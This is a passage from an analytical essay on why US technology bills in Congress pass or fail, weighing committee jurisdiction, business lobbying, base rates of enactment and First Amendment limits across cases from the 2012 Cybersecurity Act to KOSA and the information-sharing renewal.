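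There were also reasonable arguments against a cybersecurity committee. CNAS had warned before the report appeared that copying the intelligence committees would be a "deceptively incomplete" answer. Those committees oversee a fairly compact set of agencies, whereas cybersecurity affects farming, energy, transport, banking and health care. A cybersecurity committee would have to share oversight of power stations with the energy committees and of hospitals with the health committees, so jurisdictions would still overlap, with one more committee involved. Lawfare's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's Mandate to Fix Congressional Oversight* suggested a more modest step, a temporary select committee that would coordinate the others and draft legislation by a deadline. Congress did not try that either, although members have since proposed a select committee for AI.

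### Renewing the information-sharing law

The fight over the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 at first looks like the best evidence that divided committees are to blame. The act's legal protections for companies, including protection from antitrust suits, were due to expire on 30 September 2025. The White House, the main business groups and members of both parties wanted to renew them.

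The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, to extend the act through 2035 with a few changes. In the Senate, Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, had a bipartisan bill to extend it for the same period without changes. Neither bill has had a floor vote. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee and voted against KOSA in 2024, cancelled a 2025 markup at which Peters expected the committee to take up the renewal, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

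Paul says he will support a long extension if it includes an amendment he has had for more than two years. The amendment would bar the government from pressuring platforms to restrict speech, and his example is the FBI going to Twitter's headquarters. He is angry about the agency CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. Peters accuses him of confusing the agency with the law that shares its initials. The text supports Peters, because the 2015 law covers technical signs of an attack and has nothing to do with what people post. But Paul doesn't need the two to be connected to use the law's sunset date as leverage, much as Tom Coburn used the one in the African trade bill in 2012.

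The Trump administration agrees with Paul about the agency's past conduct and says it has cracked down on it. (The Biden administration denied that the work limited free speech, and said it had ended the work anyway.) Even so, Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that Trump's senior cyber officials have pressed Congress for a plain extension.

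The act expired on schedule, just as a government shutdown began. During the shutdown, Peters introduced a second bill that would have protected companies retroactively for the gap and renamed the programme the "Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act" to avoid confusion with the agency. The November 2025 funding bill that ended the shutdown revived the act until the end of January 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days, until another funding law extended it to 30 September. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts the same two lapses. Early that September, the Senate and then the House passed another stopgap, which moved the expiry date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

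Supporters have also tried to bypass Paul through the annual defence bill, which the Armed Services committees write. The House version for fiscal 2027 contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. Earlier attempts to use the defence bill ran into Paul's objections, Starks writes. Such objections matter because the negotiators normally consult the chair of any other committee whose subject a provision touches, and they usually leave out what that chair will not accept. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups, led by the Business Roundtable and including the Chamber of Commerce, wrote to ask the Armed Services leaders to include the ten-year extension in the final text. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed", so defenders have less time to warn each other.

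Senate leaders could overrule Paul if they cared enough, and one reason they haven't may be that the damage is hard to see. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange information about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not noticed "too much change" in sharing. He said the uncertainty may have deterred organisations that were thinking of starting, and that the fight had crowded out other cybersecurity questions. He wants a medium-term extension of the current text, to give Congress time to add definitions for newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. CNAS already doubted the law's value in 2020, writing that nobody had shown that information sharing produced substantial improvements. Paul's colleagues would find his position much harder to tolerate if a lapse did obvious harm.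 Each stopgap extension also relieves the pressure on Congress as it builds.

In October, Roll Call reported little sign that the standoff would end before the new Congress began in January 2027. Party rules would let Paul keep the chair if Republicans held the Senate, though he might lead the health committee instead. Peters is retiring, and the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, co-sponsored his original bill. By 23 November, with 18 days left, Congress had still not renewed the law.

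Divided committees probably do not explain the delay in renewing the 2015 act. The act came out of three committees and became law within the year. The renewal has had broad support in the committees that have voted on it, but one chairman, Paul, has held it up over a matter that none of the others raised. A single cybersecurity committee with Paul as chairman would have made him harder to get around. Because several committees had a possible claim to the bill, its supporters had a second route, through the defence bill.

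The committee explanation does explain why that route has failed so far. Paul does not chair Armed Services, but his objection carries weight in its bill because chairs defer to each other on subjects their committees oversee. That custom comes from divided jurisdiction. It also means that when more chairs share a subject, more people can object as Paul did, though most don't.

### Laws that went through many committees

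Congress passes large laws through several committees when its leaders want to. Three House committees and two Senate committees wrote parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and the leaders of each chamber merged them. The 2002 bill creating the Department of Homeland Security is a closer parallel. The House sent it to 12 standing committees, each with agencies or programmes to defend. It also set up a temporary select committee of nine members, led by the majority leader, Dick Armey of Texas. The select committee took the other committees' recommendations and decided what went into the final text. The House passed the bill about a month after its introduction. Lawfare's contributors proposed nearly the same arrangement for cybersecurity 18 years later.

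Armey's committee had an advantage that a cybersecurity committee might lack, because members of Congress largely agreed on the kind of threat they were dealing with. The committee met less than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the President had sent a draft, and few members disputed that the country needed better protection against terrorists. They still argued bitterly about the new department's labour rules, which held up the bill in the Senate until after the November elections.

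The 2012 cybersecurity bill had no such agreement behind it, even though three committee chairs sponsored it together. Its opponents included the senior Republicans on many of the same committees, so the split was within committees, along party lines, rather than between them. Bills that needed only one committee in a chamber have also failed. The 2022 privacy bill cleared House Energy and Commerce almost unanimously but never reached the floor.

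Lewallen's argument suggests that committee divisions stem partly from uncertainty about what kind of problem cybersecurity is. If it is unclear whether a cyberattack is a crime, an act of war or a product defect, then Judiciary, Armed Services and Commerce all have a fair claim, and giving the subject to a new committee would not settle the disagreement. King's account suggests that the divisions also add to the uncertainty, since members who want a bill sent to their committee will describe the problem to fit. Each probably makes the other worse, but votes in Congress don't provide a clean measure of how much.

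The committees had much the same territories in October 2015, when the Senate passed the information-sharing bill, as in November 2012, when the Cybersecurity Act failed for the second time. Those territories cannot explain why one bill passed and the other failed, so the cause must be something that changed in between. Committee boundaries better explain the content of the bills that pass. For example, the two homeland security committees wrote the 2022 incident-reporting law, which sends the reports to an agency they oversee.

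## The view that lobbying blocked the bills

The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 but supported the information-sharing law of 2015, which left out the security standards that business groups had fought hardest. This suggests that Congress could pass a bill only after business groups stopped objecting to it.

### The Chamber's campaign in 2012

The Chamber spent $66.4 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2011, more than any other trade group, according to a *Los Angeles Times* story that the Bangor Daily News reprinted. In February 2012, when the bill's standards were still mandatory, it sent Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, to testify against them. Ridge (2012), in *Securing America's Future*, argued that "light-touch" rules would become rigid once officials applied them, and that companies would work on compliance instead of security. He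 also argued that if companies all adopted similar defences, attackers would quickly learn to get round them. This last point was weak because the bill set general goals and let each company choose its methods. Ridge also opposed requiring infrastructure companies to report significant attacks to the government, a requirement Congress passed ten years later.

In July the sponsors made the standards voluntary. In a prepared statement reproduced in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*, Joseph Lieberman said they did so reluctantly, because they feared a "race to the bottom" in which some companies would save money by neglecting security. The Chamber still opposed the bill. Lardner (2012), in *US Senate fails to approve cybersecurity measure*, reported for the Associated Press that the Chamber's blog called the voluntary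 programme a "springboard" to regulation and "only a short hop to a mandatory one". On 31 July Bruce Josten, the Chamber's chief lobbyist, wrote to every senator that it might count votes on the bill in its annual scorecard of members' votes.

The sponsors answered that they were "baffled". In their letter to the Chamber's president, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*, they pointed out that the Chamber had co-written a paper in March 2011 recommending incentives for companies that voluntarily adopted security practices. They also mentioned that hackers had broken into the Chamber's own systems. On 2 August, Harry Reid told the Senate that if cloture failed it would be "principally because of the Chamber of Commerce", according to the Congressional Record. He suggested that the Republican leader hold a conference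 call with the Chamber to find out what it wanted. After the second defeat in November, he said that whatever the sponsors did was "not enough for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce", The Hill reported.

The fear that the standards would easily become mandatory had some basis, since section 103(g) would have made agencies explain each year why they had not made them mandatory. But some business groups overstated the bill's regulatory reach. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, objected that the revised bill "assigns broad new regulatory authorities" to agencies (Business Roundtable's *BRT CEO Letter to Senate Leaders Regarding Provisions in S. 3414*). The Business Roundtable (2012) conceded in its 27 July announcement of the letter that the bill created no new regulatory authorities, but still objected to new requirements for owners of critical systems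 and to the chance that the standards would become mandatory.

Later events partly supported the Chamber's view. After the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to take specific security measures. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make states check the cybersecurity of water systems, but withdrew the policy after several states and water associations sued. Both agencies relied on older laws. Blocking the 2012 bill therefore did not prevent mandates, and it left companies without the partial immunity from lawsuits that the bill offered.

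### Who else Baker blamed

Stewart Baker, a Washington lawyer who had been general counsel of the NSA and a senior official at Homeland Security, published *What Happened to the Cybersecurity Bill?* (Baker, 2012) the day after the August vote. He agreed with the Democrats that the Chamber "wanted this bill dead". By his account, Lieberman, Susan Collins and Jon Kyl made substantial efforts to meet the Chamber's concerns, and it "simply pocketed the concessions and kept campaigning".

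But Baker also blamed privacy groups, John McCain and President Obama. He estimated that roughly two-thirds of the bill's basic ideas had the support of the administration, most Senate Republicans, Reid, the sponsors and a bipartisan majority of the House. Congress could have passed those parts and left out the standards, but the White House rejected this "half-a-loaf" approach and threatened to veto the House's bill on what Baker considered flimsy grounds. If he is right, the Chamber's opposition explains why the standards failed but not why Congress passed nothing in 2012.

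His complaint that privacy groups attacked even the administration's version of information sharing needs some qualification. By 31 July, a coalition was asking senators to protect the privacy rules already in the bill as a "floor, and not the ceiling", according to the ACLU (2012). It opposed any amendment that would substitute the text of McCain's SECURE IT Act. This opposition did make a compromise harder, because Republicans wanted something close to that text.

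It is hard to tell whether the Chamber changed any votes. The Senate agreed to take up the bill by 84 to 11 on 26 July, Josten sent his letter five days later, and on 2 August only 52 senators voted to end debate. This timing is weak evidence of the Chamber's influence, because senators often vote to start debating a bill they hope to amend, and the Chamber had made its general position plain in February. Better evidence is that most Republican senators sided with business even though Michael Hayden and Michael Chertoff, both senior security officials under George W. Bush and advisers to Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, had signed a letter calling for government performance standards. But a senator who disliked regulation would have done the same without the Chamber.

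Jay Rockefeller doubted that the Chamber spoke for its members. In September 2012 he wrote to the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies, and about 300 companies replied. His staff found that very few opposed the bill outright and that many supported a voluntary programme, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of the Feedback on Cybersecurity from "Fortune 500" Companies* (2013). The staff worked for the bill's sponsor and did not say how many companies they meant by "many". The companies' support also depended on the programme staying voluntary, according to Next TV's *Sen. Commerce Staff*, and the Chamber doubted that it would. One energy executive worried that "'voluntary' will lead to 'regulated'", according to InformationWeek's *CEOs Voice Support For Cyber Legislation, With Caveats*.

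Still, the technology sector mostly favoured the bill, while many bricks-and-mortar companies opposed it, according to Congressional Digest's *Cybersecurity Bill Blocked by Senate Filibuster* (2012). Dark Reading reported that the head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, called the vote a reminder that "we have a long way still to go". So opposition was stronger among the companies that would have had to meet the standards than among those that might have sold them the equipment.

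### What the platforms spend

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, spent about $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.9 million and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.1 million. In 2026, Meta spent nearly $7.1 million in the first quarter (Issue One, *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, 2026), nearly $6 million in the second and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Its total for those nine months, about $19 million, was slightly less than in the same months of 2025.

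Lobbying spending across the industry is rising, though. Eleven technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying between January and June 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). In the second quarter, Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists, about one for every five voting members of Congress, and Meta paid for 86.

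These totals don't show how much anyone spent on a particular bill, because companies list the subjects they lobby on but not the amount for each. They also don't have to report which side they took. Meta's filings for late 2025 covered AI regulation and chip exports as well as children's safety (Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026)). The totals also leave out spending on advertising and lawsuits. NetChoice, the trade group that called the Senate's KOSA a censorship regime, reported only $60,000 of lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. It does much of its work in court, where in 2023 it won an order suspending California's children's online safety law.

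### The campaigns against the platform bills

The 2022 fight over Amy Klobuchar's antitrust bill shows how lopsided such a campaign can be. By that June, opponents had spent roughly $36 million on television and internet advertising since the start of 2021, while supporters had spent less than $200,000, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact published by the *Wall Street Journal*. Google argued that the bill could stop it from showing its own maps in search results, and Amazon argued that it might have to change Prime, its paid delivery service. Apple said the companion bill on app stores would expose iPhone users to malicious software by letting them install apps that Apple had not checked. Klobuchar's bill would have let a company defend conduct by proving that it was needed for privacy, security or the core function of its product.

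Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called Ted Cruz the day before the committee vote in January 2022. Cruz told colleagues that they had talked for about 40 minutes and that Cook had serious concerns, but he voted for the bill. Neither advertising nor Cook's call stopped the bill in committee. It stalled later, when Chuck Schumer did not schedule a vote. Lobbying may well have contributed, but the full Senate also had little time before the elections, and several Democrats wanted changes.

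The companies have opposed some children's safety rules and supported others. NetChoice argues that a duty to prevent listed harms would make the government a judge of lawful speech, and that companies would have to collect more personal data to learn which users are children. Meta has said that Congress should make app stores check ages and ask parents for consent, which would shift the job to Apple and Google. Snap, Microsoft and X endorsed KOSA in 2024, and Apple followed in 2025, so Meta could not claim to speak for the whole industry.

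Issue One also alleges that Meta tried behind the scenes to bring total immunity from child safety and privacy claims into the Senate's negotiations over KOSA. The group campaigns for KOSA and cites no document or named witness to support the allegation. Whether or not Meta tried, the House bill grants no such immunity and expressly preserves state tort law.

### Why a lobby needs only one friend

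A bill has to get past every veto point to become law, so its opponents need to stop it at only one. A platform that likes Section 230 as it stands can block a change without a majority in either chamber if a committee chair won't hold a markup or a majority leader gives the floor time to other business, and it can lobby whichever of them is easier to reach. That person may already agree with the platform or have other reasons to delay the bill, in which case the lobbyists need to do very little.

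Political scientists have noticed that lobbyists spend much of their time with members who already agree with them, which would be an odd way to change minds or buy votes. In "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbyists help these members with their work. A member of Congress cares about more subjects than the office has time for. If a lobbyist provides research, draft amendments, speeches and news of how colleagues will vote, one of those subjects takes less of the office's time, so the member does more on it.

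Suppose a senator has 100 hours of staff time a week and wants to oppose a cybersecurity bill and help local farmers. Writing a detailed critique of the bill would take 60 hours, leaving too little time for the farmers. If a trade group brings a good draft, checking it might take 10 hours, and the senator can do both. The senator's opinion hasn't changed, but the senator now actively opposes the bill. In Hall and Deardorff's model, the help works like a matching grant because it produces nothing unless the senator also puts in some effort. Lobbyists therefore have little reason to offer it to legislators who disagree with them.

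Some of what happened in 2012 fits this model well. Kay Bailey Hutchison, who already favoured SECURE IT, put a five-point critique by the Chamber into the Congressional Record and read out the names of eight other trade groups that supported her bill. Dianne Feinstein, on the other side, asked the Chamber for better wording on immunity and received nothing. Supplying it would have helped a bill that the Chamber wanted to defeat. The scorecard does not fit, since threatening to lower a senator's rating is pressure rather than help. Heritage Action applied similar pressure when its *"NO" on the Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012) made the November vote a "key vote" for conservatives.

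### Money and results in 98 policy issues

The most thorough test of what lobbying achieves is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech. They drew a random sample of lobbyists from federal disclosure reports and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from the obscure to the famous, and avoided a sample of only spectacular fights. They interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials, identified the sides on each issue and tracked which sides got what they wanted from 1999 to 2002.

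On about 60 percent of the issues, policy had not changed at all after four years. The defenders of existing policy usually won, but when policy did change, it often changed a great deal. The researchers found only a weak relationship between a side's success and its resources, such as lobbying budgets, campaign contributions and the number of well-connected lobbyists it employed. One reason is that rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. A large company could have a consumer group as an ally and another large company as an opponent, so the two sides' total resources were less unequal than the budgets of individual groups.

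That result does not show that money is useless. Wealthy groups may have won many of the earlier fights that shaped existing policy. If so, they can win again by keeping things as they are, which costs them little. The study also predates most of the companies in this dispute. Facebook did not exist until 2004, and few of the 98 issues involved anything like a campaign with $36 million on one side and almost nothing on the other. But as a general guide, the study suggests that a broad platform bill would probably fail even without heavy spending against it, so its failure is poor evidence that the spending worked.

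### Well-funded campaigns that failed

Two bills against online piracy failed in January 2012 despite rich and experienced backers. Patrick Leahy introduced the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate in May 2011, and Lamar Smith introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House that October. The bills aimed at foreign websites that distributed pirated films, music and goods. They would have let the Justice Department get court orders requiring search engines to stop listing these sites and payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with them. Early versions could also have required internet providers to block access. Film studios, record companies, drug makers and the Chamber of Commerce supported the bills. The studios' chief lobbyist was Chris Dodd, who had left the Senate a year before the bills failed. Leahy's committee approved PIPA without dissent, and about 40 senators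 co-sponsored it.

Ron Wyden blocked quick passage by objecting, which gave opponents several months to organise. They feared that the bills would break parts of the internet and silence lawful sites. On 18 January 2012 the English Wikipedia replaced its articles with a protest page for 24 hours. Google covered its logo with a black bar and collected about seven million petition signatures. The news organisation ProPublica counted 80 members of Congress who supported the bills that morning and 31 who opposed them. A day later it counted 65 supporters and 101 opponents. On 20 January Reid called off a cloture vote on PIPA, and neither bill reached a floor vote.

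The technology companies that won also had money, and they were defending existing law. The Chamber lost in January of that year, when it wanted a new law, and won in August, when it wanted to stop one. It had the same lobbyists and much the same budget both times, and it faced the same senators, so defending existing law seems to have mattered more than resources.

Companies that defend existing law sometimes lose, as ByteDance did in 2024. On 7 March, the day a House committee was to vote on the TikTok bill, the app showed users a message urging them to call Congress, and calls flooded members' offices. The committee approved the bill 50 to 0. Several members took the calls as proof that the app could mobilise Americans for a foreign owner. This kind of protest had worked for Wikipedia, but it made things worse for TikTok because the app's power to influence the public was the harm the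 bill addressed.

Business needs Congress to renew the information-sharing law of 2015, but it has not yet overcome Rand Paul's objection to a long renewal. This case counts against the view that business gets what it wants from Congress.

### Killing bills, narrowing them and keeping them vague

People who blame lobbying may mean that it kills bills, narrows them, or keeps their definitions vague. These claims need different evidence, and some are much easier to support than others.

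To show that lobbying killed a bill, we would have to identify someone at a veto point who would otherwise have let it through. A rich group's opposition to a bill that died is not enough, since most bills die. Useful evidence would include private papers, testimony from staff, or a senator who changed position after hearing from a lobby when nothing else had changed. The piracy bills come closest to meeting this standard, because members publicly reversed themselves within a day, though mainly because of a mass protest. For the Cybersecurity Act, the evidence is statements by Reid and Baker and a suggestive sequence of votes. For the 2022 antitrust bills, nobody has shown why Schumer held back.

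Lobbying's role in narrowing bills is easier to trace, because one can compare successive drafts with what lobbyists asked for. The sponsors of the Cybersecurity Act dropped mandatory standards to answer business objections, and Lieberman said so. In 2013 Rockefeller and John Thune introduced a much smaller bill on voluntary standards, research and training. The Chamber's chief lobbyist praised its "very sensible and nonregulatory provisions" (Josten, in *Letter supporting S. 1353, the "Cybersecurity Act of 2013"*), and the bill became one of the five laws of December 2014. Rockefeller had argued for regulation on the Senate floor in 2012, so his own preference is unlikely to explain the smaller bill. The 2022 incident-reporting law changed in a similar way. A leading Senate bill in 2021 would have given companies 24 hours to report an attack, business groups asked for 72, and the law allows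 72. Congress imposed the duty that Ridge had opposed, but in a form that companies found easier to accept.

The evidence that lobbying keeps definitions vague is the weakest. Stronger evidence would show lobbyists resisting clear wording, or supporting loose wording because it was loose. In 2012, the wording they wanted depended on its effect. Ridge complained that officials would have too much discretion in deciding which companies the standards covered. In November the Chamber complained that the bill's definition of cyber threat information was too strict and would discourage sharing. It wanted tight wording for duties and loose wording for legal protection. NetChoice likewise attacks vague lists of harms, since vagueness gives it an argument in court.

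Lobbyists might also keep a definition unsettled by raising different fears with different members. During the 2022 antitrust fight, industry groups warned Democrats that Klobuchar's bill would make it harder to remove hateful posts. Four Democratic senators, including Wyden, asked her to rule that out, while Cruz supported the bill partly because he hoped it would protect conservatives from discrimination by platforms. The industry was using a disagreement that already existed, since Cruz and Ed Markey had taken opposite sides on the same question in 2020. Showing that lobbying prolonged the disagreement would require evidence that Klobuchar had wording both sides would accept and that lobbyists talked one of them out of it.

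## Testing the explanations against bills that passed and bills that failed

Nearly all bills introduced in Congress lapse, so the failure of technology bills needs a special explanation only if bills like these usually pass. All three explanations assume that something went wrong with technology bills in particular.

### How often bills become law

Members introduced 15,234 bills in 2021 and 2022, and Congress enacted 362 public laws, a rate of 2.4 percent, according to Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024). The rate was 2.7 percent in 2011 and 2012, when the Senate twice blocked the Cybersecurity Act, and 8.4 percent in 1947 and 1948. It has probably fallen further since 2022. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, which counts more kinds of measure, lists 19,315 for 2023 and 2024, of which Congress completed 275. TribLive, using figures from the tracking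 website GovTrack, reported that the present Congress had enacted 79 of the 14,273 measures introduced in its first 14½ months. Cloture votes, which end Senate debate, also often fail. Brookings counts 73 attempts in 2011 and 2012, of which 32 failed.

Cybersecurity bills have become law more often than average. About 10 percent of those the Congressional Research Service counted between 2013 and 2024 were enacted, compared with roughly 3 percent of all bills between 2013 and 2022, according to Brookings. This comparison overstates the difference, because the Service included measures enacted as part of larger packages, while Brookings counted only whole acts. Of the 136 cybersecurity bills in the Service's count that passed one chamber, about two-thirds went no further, so it isn't very unusual that KOSA passed the Senate and then stalled in the House.

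Counting whole acts also misses a lot of lawmaking. The average public law grew from 2.5 pages in 1947 and 1948 to 24 pages in 2021 and 2022, partly because Congress now combines many bills into one. The University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* reports that the Center for Effective Lawmaking, which scores members of Congress, found that hundreds of bills became law in 2023 and 2024 "embedded within larger legislative packages". The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2025) therefore credits a sponsor when another bill that becomes law includes substantial portions of the sponsor's bill. By that standard, the 2015 information-sharing law and the 2022 incident-reporting law both count as successes, though neither became law as a separate act.

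A rate of 2 or 3 percent is a poor benchmark for famous bills, since many of the 15,234 had no serious backing. The political scientist Sarah Binder devised a better measure, using *New York Times* editorials to identify the issues that mattered in each Congress and then calculating the share on which Congress had enacted nothing by the end. In *Stalemate* (2003) and later updates, she found that this share had risen over half a century and had reached about three-quarters in some recent Congresses. She also found that deadlock is more likely when the House and Senate are further apart in their policy views, which a count of party control misses.

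If a prominent issue has a one in four chance of producing a law in each Congress, it has about a 32 percent chance of failing four times in a row (0.75⁴). No comprehensive privacy law has passed in the four Congresses since 2019, when senators introduced rival bills. Low odds alone could plausibly explain that record, without any special defect in the bills.

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains why the odds are so bad. Krehbiel arranges lawmakers on a line by the policy they want and identifies whose votes a change needs. Suppose 100 senators disagree about how strict the rules on power companies should be. Senator 1 wants a strictness of 99, senator 2 wants 98, and so on down to senator 100, who wants none. A bill to tighten the rules needs the 60 strictest senators, and the last of these, senator 60, wants 40. A bill to loosen them needs the 60 most lenient, and the strictest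 of those, senator 41, wants 59. If existing law stands at 50, senator 60 blocks any tightening and senator 41 blocks any loosening. Any law between 40 and 59 stays where it is, even if hardly anyone likes it.

If existing law is at 10 instead, senator 60 prefers anything up to 70 to no change, so the Senate can tighten the rules a great deal. In this model, an attack or scandal leads to a law when it convinces the pivotal senator that existing rules are much weaker than they seemed. The attacks of late 2012 evidently did not, since no opponent of the Cybersecurity Act changed sides on the substance.

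The model fits the 2012 votes fairly well, because most of the opposition came from one end of the ideological spectrum, but it fits KOSA badly. KOSA won 91 votes in the Senate, enough to get past every senator who could have been pivotal, and stalled because House leaders did not schedule it. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, in *Setting the Agenda* (2005), argue that a majority party's leaders routinely keep bills off the floor if most of their own party would oppose them. That seems closer to what happened in the House, though nobody has published a count of how many Republicans opposed the duty of care.

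Base rates explain much of why Congress has no comprehensive law, but they don't explain why it passed the TikTok law in seven weeks and has left KOSA unfinished for more than four years.

### What the First Amendment lets a platform bill forbid

The First Amendment may explain that difference. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech by its content, which means the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. Some kinds of speech get little or no protection, including true threats, fraud, obscenity, sexual images of children, and speech that is part of a crime such as a drug sale. The harms listed in the House's children's bill closely match these categories, and those listed only in the Senate's bill fall outside them.

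In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The state offered psychological studies linking the games to aggression. The Court found that the studies showed at most a correlation, and refused to create a new category of unprotected speech directed at children. Courts could demand the same proof of causation before upholding a duty to prevent eating disorders.

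KOSA's supporters answer that its duty of care applies to a product's design and not to the posts. It is not yet clear whether that distinction will hold up in court. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws limiting what platforms could take down, the Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed is expression. That makes a bill like Josh Hawley's, which would have required political neutrality, harder to defend. But the majority expressly declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. It is therefore unsettled whether a company is expressing itself when its app shows a girl a third dieting video merely because she lingered over the first two.

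The government won other recent cases. In January 2025 the Court upheld the TikTok law based on Congress's aim of stopping China from collecting Americans' data, so it did not have to decide whether fear of Chinese influence over what people watch would have been enough. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography websites to check users' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny, an easier test under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. States may already keep sexual material from minors, so the decision helps age checks for pornography far more than it helps a duty concerning anxiety.

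This explanation overlaps with the one about definitions, since the Constitution makes some definitions of harm much safer to enact than others. But it does not apply to every bill. Security standards for utilities and a ban on Amazon favouring its own batteries raise few speech problems. Constitutional doubts also do not always stop Congress from acting. In 1996 it made showing minors "indecent" material online a crime, and the Court struck that down a year later. Congress passed a narrower version in 1998, which the courts blocked before it took effect. More recently, 91 senators voted for KOSA despite knowing about *Brown*.

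Britain's experience suggests that the dispute over free speech would exist without the First Amendment. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 imposes duties of care on platforms. In late 2022, after Conservative members of Parliament objected on free speech grounds, the government dropped the bill's duties covering "legal but harmful" material seen by adults, though it kept duties to protect children from such material. A British government can normally pass a bill its own party supports, so it could settle the dispute and pass the bill, whereas the same dispute can stop a bill in Congress.

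### Nine cases

The table compares nine measures on the conditions that the various explanations treat as decisive. A question mark means that the code is doubtful.

| Measure | Narrow agreed harm | Committees | Industry opposition | Triggering event | Must-pass vehicle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act, 2012 | No | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Failed |
| Information-sharing law, 2015 | Yes? | 2 | No? | Yes | Yes | Law |
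| Incident-reporting law, 2022 | No? | 1 | No? | Yes | Yes | Law |
| Privacy bill, 2022 | No | 1 | Yes? | No | No | Failed |
| Antitrust bills, 2022 | No | 1 | Yes | No | No | Failed |
| TikTok law, 2024 | Yes | 1 | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Law |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Yes | 1 | No | Yes | No | Law |
| Children's safety bills, 2022–2026 | No | 1? | Yes | Yes | No | Not law |
| Ten-year information-sharing renewal, 2025–2026 | Yes? | 1 | No | No | No? | Not law |

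A harm is narrow if a company could tell from the text which act or event the bill covers, and agreed if the bill's leading opponents accepted that this act or event was harmful. The committee figure is the number of committees that wrote or approved part of the text, in whichever chamber had more, excluding the committee in charge of any larger bill that carried it. Industry opposition means that companies the measure would regulate, or their trade groups, campaigned against the final text. A triggering event is an attack, leak or scandal that sponsors used to argue for the measure in the year before they introduced it or while it was pending. A must-pass vehicle is a larger bill, expected to pass, that carried the measure into law.

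Several bills could be coded the other way. The 2015 law's harm gets a "yes" because the law defines the information that companies may share, but it covers any cyber threat, large or small. The 2022 incident-reporting law gets a "no" because Congress left the agency CISA to decide which incidents and companies it covers, although the part about ransom payments is clear. Apple and Twitter criticised the 2015 bill on privacy grounds, while the Chamber of Commerce supported it. Business groups wanted changes to the 2022 bill and mostly accepted the result. On the privacy bill, the Chamber objected to letting individuals sue, but some companies wanted a federal law badly enough to accept a compromise. Nancy Pelosi and Maria Cantwell, who stopped the bill, thought it was too weak.

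Three of the TikTok law's codes are doubtful. Only one company fought the law, and the clearest event, the app's own campaign of calls to Congress, began after the bill was introduced. The foreign aid package that carried it was not an annual bill, though leaders of both parties were determined to pass it. The House also referred the 2026 children's bill to its Judiciary Committee, so the bill's committee entry might be 2. Funding bills have carried short extensions but not the ten-year renewal.

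### Narrow harms and industry opposition

In seven of the nine cases, the bill became law if it addressed a narrow, agreed harm and did not become law otherwise. The exceptions are the incident-reporting law and the information-sharing renewal. Recoding the doubtful cases changes this total little. Coding the incident-reporting law as "yes" would raise it to eight. The renewal would extend nearly the same text as the 2015 law, so the two must have the same code. Since only the 2015 law has passed, one of the two will always fit the pattern and the other will not.

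Industry opposition also matches the outcome in seven cases, counting a match when an unopposed bill became law or an opposed one failed. The narrow bills were mostly the ones industry did not oppose, because a ban on unusual conduct costs most companies little. It is therefore hard to tell whether a narrow bill passed because it was narrow or because industry did not oppose it.

Narrow bills that faced real opposition would separate the explanations, but the table has only one. Of the five measures that industry opposed, only the TikTok law targeted a narrow harm, and it was the only one to pass. This favours the view that a narrowly defined harm helps a bill pass, but ByteDance was an unusually weak opponent. It was foreign-owned, the security agencies were against it, and competitors such as Meta and Google stood to gain its users.

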